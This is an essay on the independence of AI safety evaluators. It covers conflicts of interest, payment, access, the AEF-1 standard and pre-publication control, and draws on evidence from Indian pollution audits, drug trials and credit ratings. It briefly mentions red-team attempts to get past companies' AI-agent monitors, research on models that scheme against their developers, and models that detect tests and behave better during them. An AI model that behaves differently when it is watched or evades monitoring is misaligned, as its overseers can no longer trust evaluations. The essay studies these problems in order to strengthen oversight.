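# Independence of AI safety verifiers: conflicts of interest, funding in escrow, contract termination and pre-publication review

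## What does it mean for an AI verifier to be independent?

An AI safety verifier, also called an evaluator, assessor or auditor, is an outside organisation that checks an AI developer's systems, its safety practices, or the claims it makes about them. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which are built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A verifier is independent to the extent that its findings depend on the evidence and not on whether they suit the developer. This is hard to achieve because the developer usually picks the verifier and decides what it may see, and often pays it.

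### Who does the checking

Small specialist organisations, many of them nonprofits, do much of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI systems can do without human help and how well their developers keep them under control. In 2026 METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce has begun to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. SecureBio tests models for biological capabilities that bear on biosecurity and checks how well their safeguards hold.

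Commercial firms do this work too. The consulting company Accenture checks Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Goodfire offers a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Governments have their own institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute, and sometimes hire help. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute took on the data company Scale AI, partly because an in-house testing operation would have been expensive and slow to build. Scale AI announced the arrangement in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

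Some verifiers measure a model's capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds a third kind of work, assessing a company's safety protocols. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want verifiers to do much more of the third. By frontier AI auditing they mean a thorough outside check on whether developers' claims about safety and security are true and whether their systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor would need secure access to a great deal of non-public information. The auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside it without ever being released, and testing one model reveals little about whether a thief could steal it. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information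 security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, while at level 4 it can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. So even a fully independent verifier currently has to trust a fair amount of what the developer tells it.

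### Third parties and independence

Product certifiers classify checks by who carries them out. A manufacturer that inspects its own product carries out a first-party check, a customer that inspects what it is buying carries out a second-party check, and an organisation that is neither maker nor user carries out a third-party check. A hospital that tests an AI model before buying it would be a second party. The reports that AI developers publish alongside new models are first-party documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded the limits of his own company's reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in an essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

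A verifier that neither made nor is buying the model it tests may still not be independent. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two OpenAI models at least as well aligned as its own and saw some concerning behaviour in two others, mostly around misuse. It is hard to call these tests independent, because a competitor gains from finding faults and, in a mutual exercise, may also test leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment back.

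A verifier can be a third party without being independent. Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor weighs the evidence without regard to who benefits. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew the auditor's circumstances would conclude that the auditor had that state of mind. METR's disclosures illustrate the difference. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. These circumstances give a sceptical reader grounds to wonder whether METR has ever softened a finding, though they are not evidence that it has. Because readers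 cannot inspect a verifier's state of mind, rules about independence mostly address circumstances, which people can disclose, prohibit or write into a contract.

### Why the reader has to rely on it

A reader who distrusts an ordinary scientific paper can check the evidence in it, but verifiers of frontier AI often cannot publish their evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. According to Apollo Research, third parties are useful in large part because they can study the sensitive material and report only their conclusions.

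METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses what Anthropic wrote about the automation of AI research in its February 2026 risk report. The evidence includes five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where such material informed its conclusions, but readers cannot see the missing passages.

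As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks a developer's safety claim is as likely to be true as false. A careful verifier endorses 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its endorsement should raise the reader's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A verifier anxious to keep its client endorses 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so its endorsement should raise the estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The two verifiers might write identical reports. A reader who can't see the evidence therefore has to estimate how often the verifier would endorse a false claim. That depends heavily on the verifier's incentives, and also on its skill, since a verifier that misses faults by accident produces the same numbers.

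### How a developer can influence a verifier

The most familiar threat to a verifier's independence is a tie to the developer, such as owning its shares, doing other business with it, hoping for a job there, or having friends on its staff. Accenture is the clearest current example. It had been running a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 when Anthropic named it an evaluator, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

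Payment can influence a verifier that has no other ties to the developer, and it need not be in cash. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and with tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. A developer can also influence a verifier through its power to end a contract or let it lapse. It can decline to renew without objecting to a finding or giving any reason, and the next verifier can still infer that an unwelcome finding could lose it the contract.

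A developer can also control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, as late as 5 October 2026, over what evaluators inside their offices could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

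Finally, the developer controls access, and can weaken a report by restricting it, without editing the text. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but in the end got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for such evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators work so quickly because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

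A developer that is blocked from influencing a verifier in one way can sometimes use another, so it is risky to judge any one safeguard alone. A verifier with guaranteed funding can still wait weeks for a login, and one that is free to publish anything may have been shown very little.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

These problems mainly concerned specialists until September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve AI capabilities more slowly. The one step Anthropic committed to take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, which are verifiers whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would verify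 that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Neither pledge settled what would make such a team credible. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on the subject, and more than 100 people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

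1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
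4. Companies do not retaliate, in court or otherwise, against reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that they can be confident will continue in such cases.
5. Evaluators get the access that senior staff doing comparable risk assessments have, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

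Together, the conditions address every route of influence described above. The funding condition is the least developed because the signatories state an aim but propose no mechanism. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from good terms, though that does not make the terms wrong. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the first condition.

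The first teams arrived over the following two months. In the same period, the large developers promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

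### Independence, competence and access

Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for an evaluator, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports two more from the same announcement, access and the freedom to publish. A verifier can easily have one of these and lack another. A university researcher with no ties to any developer may be able to test only the public product. Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of expertise when they tested each other's models, but they were rivals. Goodfire's team at OpenAI will have deep access, analysing the insides of models in training, but the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that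 this looks a lot like contract work.

Thezvi rates OpenAI's choice of evaluators highly but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the job Amodei listed first. OpenAI calls this a first phase. If thezvi is right about the terms, the public would not learn whether OpenAI keeps those commitments even if the evaluators were wholly independent.

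Shallow access is also becoming a more serious problem. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better during tests, so a verifier with no conflict of interest that sees only a model's answers could pass a dangerous model in good faith. Apollo Research (2026) argues for this reason that external evaluators need to examine models from the inside.

It is also hard for a verifier to be both competent and independent. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and people who understand frontier models have mostly learned about them at or near the companies that build them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety assessor with a background in nuclear power, told NPR that needing experts will probably mean that "their paths, their careers have crossed". A ban on every tie would leave very few people to do the work. Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators can make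 up for knowing less than a developer about its training runs by pooling specialised expertise and using it across several companies. Developers, however, worry that their secrets will reach competitors. One measure under discussion in October, according to Reuters, would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect intellectual property but make each embedded team dependent on a single developer.

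## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

Researchers in pollution auditing, drug testing and credit rating have compared checks paid for by a company with a stake in the result with checks paid for by someone else. In most studies, the checks the company paid for were more favourable to it, although some studies found no difference and economists disagree about how to interpret the credit-rating evidence. The strongest study is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. The reform it tested simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and who checked the work, so the trial is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing only one of these.

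### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factories in this trial hired and paid private audit firms, whose teams visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

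Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system, and the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
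2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

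Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges, unannounced, to a sample of plants outside the reform so that they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, while auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

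Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants in the reform. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. The reform did not end false reporting, though. Under it, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

Plants in the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants outside the reform. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants outside the reform. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within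 the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if, for example, back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, but the rate was similar in both groups and the main findings held after adjusting for it. The trial persuaded the regulator to change its audit system. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015.

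### Which parts of the reform mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a pool, the higher fee and the back-checks, because every plant in the reform got all four. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone. If a pool pays the auditor but the factory still picks it, the factory can choose a lenient one. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee, or return part of it to the client, and still make up the numbers. Random assignment does little good if the fee does not cover the cost of taking samples.

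The accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the reform rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, relative to the other plants and to the existing trend. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the reform were already reporting more pollution before the bonus, so the other parts had some effect without it. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had an unexpected back-check at a plant outside the reform became more accurate at such plants.

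The money in the central pool came from funds the researchers had raised for the study, not from the factories. The trial therefore tested what happens when the audited company neither pays for nor chooses its auditor. It did not test an arrangement in which the company supplies the money but loses control of it, which matters for proposals to have AI developers pay in advance.

### Drug trials

Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, so researchers have had many sponsored trials to study. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

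| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies. The estimate for harms is based on four papers and is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

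The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps participants and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83), so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

These comparisons do not prove that sponsorship causes favourable results, because a company may pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work, or test them against weak competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials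 with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, an increase of about half over the base of 0.35.

Most of this effect seems to have come from sponsors leaving disappointing trials unpublished, more than from any slant in how the trials were run. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap narrowed considerably, and she found no sign, in the features she could observe, that sponsors had designed their trials to favour their own drugs. The effect was also smaller after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

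The pattern does not hold everywhere in medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies in surgery, of which five found an association between sponsorship and positive outcomes. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association.

Sharing the cost with funders outside the industry may reduce bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that only industry had funded, and in 80% of those that also had other funders. But the two groups may have differed in many other ways, and 80% is still high.

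### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The large American agencies first charged investors for ratings, then switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds, which gives an agency a reason to please the companies it rates. Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between the two switches to test how the change affected S&P's ratings, with Moody's rating of the same bond as the benchmark.

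S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to be generous, because it could expect higher fees or the bond had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switches and interprets them in nearly the opposite way. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors, possibly because companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. If so, charging issuers introduced some bias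 but also gave agencies more information, which may have outweighed the bias.

Changing who pays can also introduce a different bias. In a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies on behalf of investors tended to give ratings that suited the client's position. They did so less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it is a reason to consider which findings any new payer would prefer.

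### How choice and payment bias a report

A developer that chooses its verifier can get a favourable report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose, using invented figures, that each verifier has a 30% chance of sincerely judging a flawed safety case to be adequate, independently of the others. A verifier picked at random passes it 30% of the time. A developer that can sound out four verifiers and hire one that considers the case adequate will get a pass about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Paying in advance doesn't prevent this, because the developer chooses the verifier before it pays. Over time, verifiers may also notice who gets hired and cultivate a reputation for leniency, as Duflo and colleagues think auditors in Gujarat had reason to do.

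Fear of losing income can bias a verifier after it has been hired. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Advance payment acts most directly on this fear, because a developer cannot withhold money it has already handed over for good. But it protects only the money already paid. If a verifier has, say, $1 million secured for this year's work and hopes for another $4 million from renewals, most of the pressure remains.

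In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. A bond issuer that disliked a rating could presumably still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues mention the agreement but write that they know of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

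Fear of losing income for being wrong can also make verifiers more careful. Auditors in the Gujarat reform earned more than the usual price and could expect to lose future work if back-checks showed their reports were inaccurate. Unconditional advance payment would protect careless verifiers as well as those willing to report unwelcome findings, so it needs a separate check on quality.

The remaining mechanism is unconscious bias. Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in articles in 1997 and 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests psychologically cannot stay impartial, however honest they are. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when their incentives changed, so their ties to factories had not made accuracy impossible. But this is only limited evidence about unconscious bias, because reporting a measurement that you never took is not an unconscious error,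 and the reform loosened the auditors' ties to factories at the same time as it changed their financial incentives. The mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies looks more like what Bazerman describes, because interpreting a result leaves room for wishful thinking, though deliberate spin would produce the same mismatch.

Paying verifiers in advance could reduce unconscious bias somewhat, because they would no longer worry that harsh criticism might lose their organisation its funding. They would still know who paid them and be on friendly terms with the people whose work they assess, so some bias could remain. Embedded evaluators, who share an office with those people, may be especially susceptible.

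### What carries over to AI

All of this evidence comes from outside AI. Brundage and colleagues considered alternatives to payment by the audited company, including insurers and pools run by regulators, and wrote in January 2026 that empirical evidence on how well they work "remains limited". They recommended more research and declined to endorse any one payment model. They also argued that AI assessors may soften their findings to protect their access to future models. This is plausible, but they inferred it from incentives and did not measure how often it happens.

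I expect the bias to run in the same direction in AI, since nothing about choosing and paying a verifier makes AI an obvious exception. Its size is much harder to guess. In Gujarat, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, everyone used the same measuring procedure, and a second team could return ten days later and repeat the reading. Parts of AI testing resemble this, such as running a fixed set of biology questions. But no instrument measures the probability that a model would sabotage its developer's research, or that a company's monitoring would catch it. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so a second team might not be examining the same system.

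Without a true value to check findings against, biased verifiers are harder to catch, and honest ones can more easily talk themselves into a comfortable conclusion. An accuracy bonus is also hard to design, because if two verifiers disagree about whether a model is scheming, someone has to decide which was accurate before paying the bonus. Paying a verifier for agreeing with a second one would be risky, since both might learn to give the expected answer.

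One way around this is to create cases where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a neutral body could give verifiers a model with a planted fault, or plant a gap in a developer's safeguards, and record which verifiers report it. This would measure skill and candour together, and only for faults that people know how to plant. The developer would also have to cooperate, and could then warn the verifier.

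Random assignment would be awkward too. The Gujarat audits were routine enough for one certified firm to replace another, but a specialist in biological risk cannot take over an investigation of scheming. Verifiers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where this learning takes a lot of effort, and AI seems to be one of them. It would be easier to let someone other than the developer choose from a short list of qualified organisations. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* would do this.

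Money is also a smaller part of the problem in AI than it was in Gujarat. Even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, needs developers to give it access. An auditor in Gujarat did not depend on the factory's goodwill, because the regulator ran the scheme and assigned each factory its auditor. A developer that pays a verifier generously in advance but can choose a different one for its next model has adopted one part of the Gujarat reform without the parts that made it hard to shop for a lenient auditor.

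## Which ties disqualify a verifier, and which need only be disclosed?

Under the rules for both AI evaluators and financial auditors, the company being checked should not control the verifier or pay it more for a favourable finding. The rules differ on most other ties, such as a tester's recent job at the company. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for AI evaluators, generally requires evaluators to disclose such ties, while American rules for financial auditors ban many of them even if the auditor discloses them.

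Recusal, in which the person with the tie leaves the work to colleagues, is stricter than disclosure but milder than a ban. It suits ties that belong to one person, such as shares or a spouse's job, but it doesn't help when a contract pays everyone's salary. Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the weakest, because readers still have to guess how much the tie affected the findings, often without seeing the evidence.

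### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. On its *Governance* page, Transluce describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says that it founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and the Forum's chair, as the first author of AEF-1. It also lists Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio as authors.

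AEF-1 covers more than conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a standard for whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, autonomy and openness about methods. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. It needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. It also decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. They also ask whether the evaluator could keep working on its own terms from one model to the next.

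The main conflict rules are in sections 2.2 and 2.4. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes and criticises both. Section 2.2 sets a pass-or-fail condition that the system provider (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and its numbered items cover particular ties, such as equity stakes and employment. On this wording, an evaluator that the developer does not control can satisfy section 2.4 whatever its ties are, as long as it discloses them.

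A checklist turns these requirements into questions for the evaluator to answer. One question, which repeats an item in section 2.4, is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously work[s] for the system provider or its direct competitors". The general duty in section 2.4 is much broader than that. Most of Bak-Coleman's criticisms concern ties that a conscientious evaluator would report under that duty but that no checklist question specifically covers.

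The Forum's letter of September 2026 names three early adopters. Transluce used AEF-1 for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio refers to it in its published principles. All three employ people who helped write AEF-1, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions its staff's contribution. So far, adoption mainly shows that the drafters will apply their own rules. The letter names no developer as an adopter. Its signatories want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

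### What financial auditors may not do

The American audit rules followed a scandal. In the early 2000s Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared, because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Three of its sections have obvious counterparts in AI:

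- Section 201 bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems, and internal audit. Services not on the list, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the company's audit committee.
- Section 203 requires rotation. The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over after five years in a row. The firm itself can stay.
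- Section 206 imposes a cooling-off period. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the previous year.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a more general independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. It legally requires auditors to appear independent to a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. It also lists specific ties that disqualify an auditor. The audit firm, people on the audit team, and their spouses and dependants may not own any of the client's shares. The rule forbids fees that depend on the result and most direct business relationships with the client.

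*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as audit firms must. But audit firms make these disclosures to the client's audit committee, and they are also banned from having certain ties. Requiring AI evaluators only to disclose their conflicts would be a much looser rule than the one auditors follow.

Medical journals rely more on disclosure, but they look back further. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors generally covers the previous 36 months. An author with such a tie can usually still publish, with the tie disclosed to readers.

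### Ownership and shares

A developer that owns its verifier can replace the verifier's managers or cut its budget, so a promise of editorial freedom offers little protection. AEF-1 treats control by the developer as disqualifying, and the Forum's letter rules out evaluators that frontier developers own or govern. An audit firm controlled by its client would fail the SEC's general test.

A minority stake is less clear-cut. If a developer held 10% of a verifier and had no seat on its board, AEF-1 would require disclosure, but the stake would probably not count as control. Apollo Research sets itself a stricter rule in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It takes no investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and no grants from them outside its evaluation contracts. This rule has become more important since January 2026, when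 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, because this type of for-profit company, which has a stated social purpose, can sell shares to investors.

Owning shares in the developer gives a tester a more direct incentive. For example, a tester who held $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a damaging report lowered the price by 5%. The SEC's rule would disqualify the whole audit firm if someone on the team held even one share. Apollo instead recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

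In AI, recusing an employee who holds equity in a developer seems better than banning the whole verifier, partly because a ban would penalise the verifier for a tie that the employee often cannot end. Koivula and Tlaie note that some technical talent for assessments may come from AI companies, and that such people usually cannot cash out their equity for some time. This case for recusal weakens once a developer's shares trade publicly, because a former employee can then usually sell them after a waiting period.

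Rules also have to specify whose shares count. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves the company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and then evaluates the company. He argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch this. The SEC's rule treats a spouse's or dependant's shares like the auditor's own, but a sibling's shares disqualify the auditor only if the sibling controls the company or holds more than 5% of its equity. A co-founder's stake might well exceed 5%. But the SEC's specific ban would not cover a sister with a few thousand dollars of shares either, so AEF-1 differs less from audit practice on ordinary family holdings than the example suggests.

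Close personal relationships, such as those METR has disclosed, are harder to regulate because it is hard to define which friendships should disqualify a verifier. A general rule can probably require only disclosure, except that partners and close relatives of the people whose work is under review would have to recuse themselves.

### Payment and other business

The Forum's letter, Apollo's policy and the SEC's rule all forbid pay that depends on what the verifier finds. Disclosing such pay would do little good, because a reader who knew that a verifier would earn a bonus for clearing a model could not tell whether the clearance was sincere, and would do best to ignore the report. A bonus for accuracy, like the one in the Gujarat trial, does not raise the same problem, because it does not favour one conclusion over another.

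An ordinary fee is widely considered acceptable. Apollo argues that companies should pay evaluators a fair market price, at least until other funding mechanisms become promising, and it generally asks them to do so. METR relies on donations instead, but it uses tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Such benefits beyond the evaluation itself can undermine an escrow if a developer is free to add or withdraw them.

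The rules differ on whether a verifier may do other business with the developer. The SEC's rule bans most direct business relationships, and the Forum's letter bans "other significant commercial business" without defining "significant". AEF-1 disqualifies an evaluator over such a contract only if it gives the developer control; otherwise the evaluator must disclose the contract as a potential conflict. Because of its joint business with Anthropic, Accenture would fail the SEC's rule if that rule applied to AI verifiers, but it could plausibly pass AEF-1 by disclosing the relationship.

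The letter's rule is better here. A verifier's other business with a developer can be worth far more than the evaluation, and the developer can withdraw it without touching the evaluation contract. Enron's consulting fees, for example, were worth a great deal to Andersen. Recusal does not help, since the whole firm benefits from the business. Some threshold still seems sensible, because a verifier that once sold a developer two training days has little to lose.

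### Past and future employers

AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Section 2.4 requires only that these ties be disclosed, while the SEC's rule disqualifies an audit firm whose professional staff work for the client. A ban seems right for anyone on a verifier's team who also works for the developer, since one of that person's employers would be reviewing the other.

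Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that the question ignores jobs that ended recently and jobs that have not started yet. He gives three examples:

1. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* credits him under evaluations and infrastructure, and it evaluated OpenAI, but his recent job does not appear in its AEF-1 checklist.
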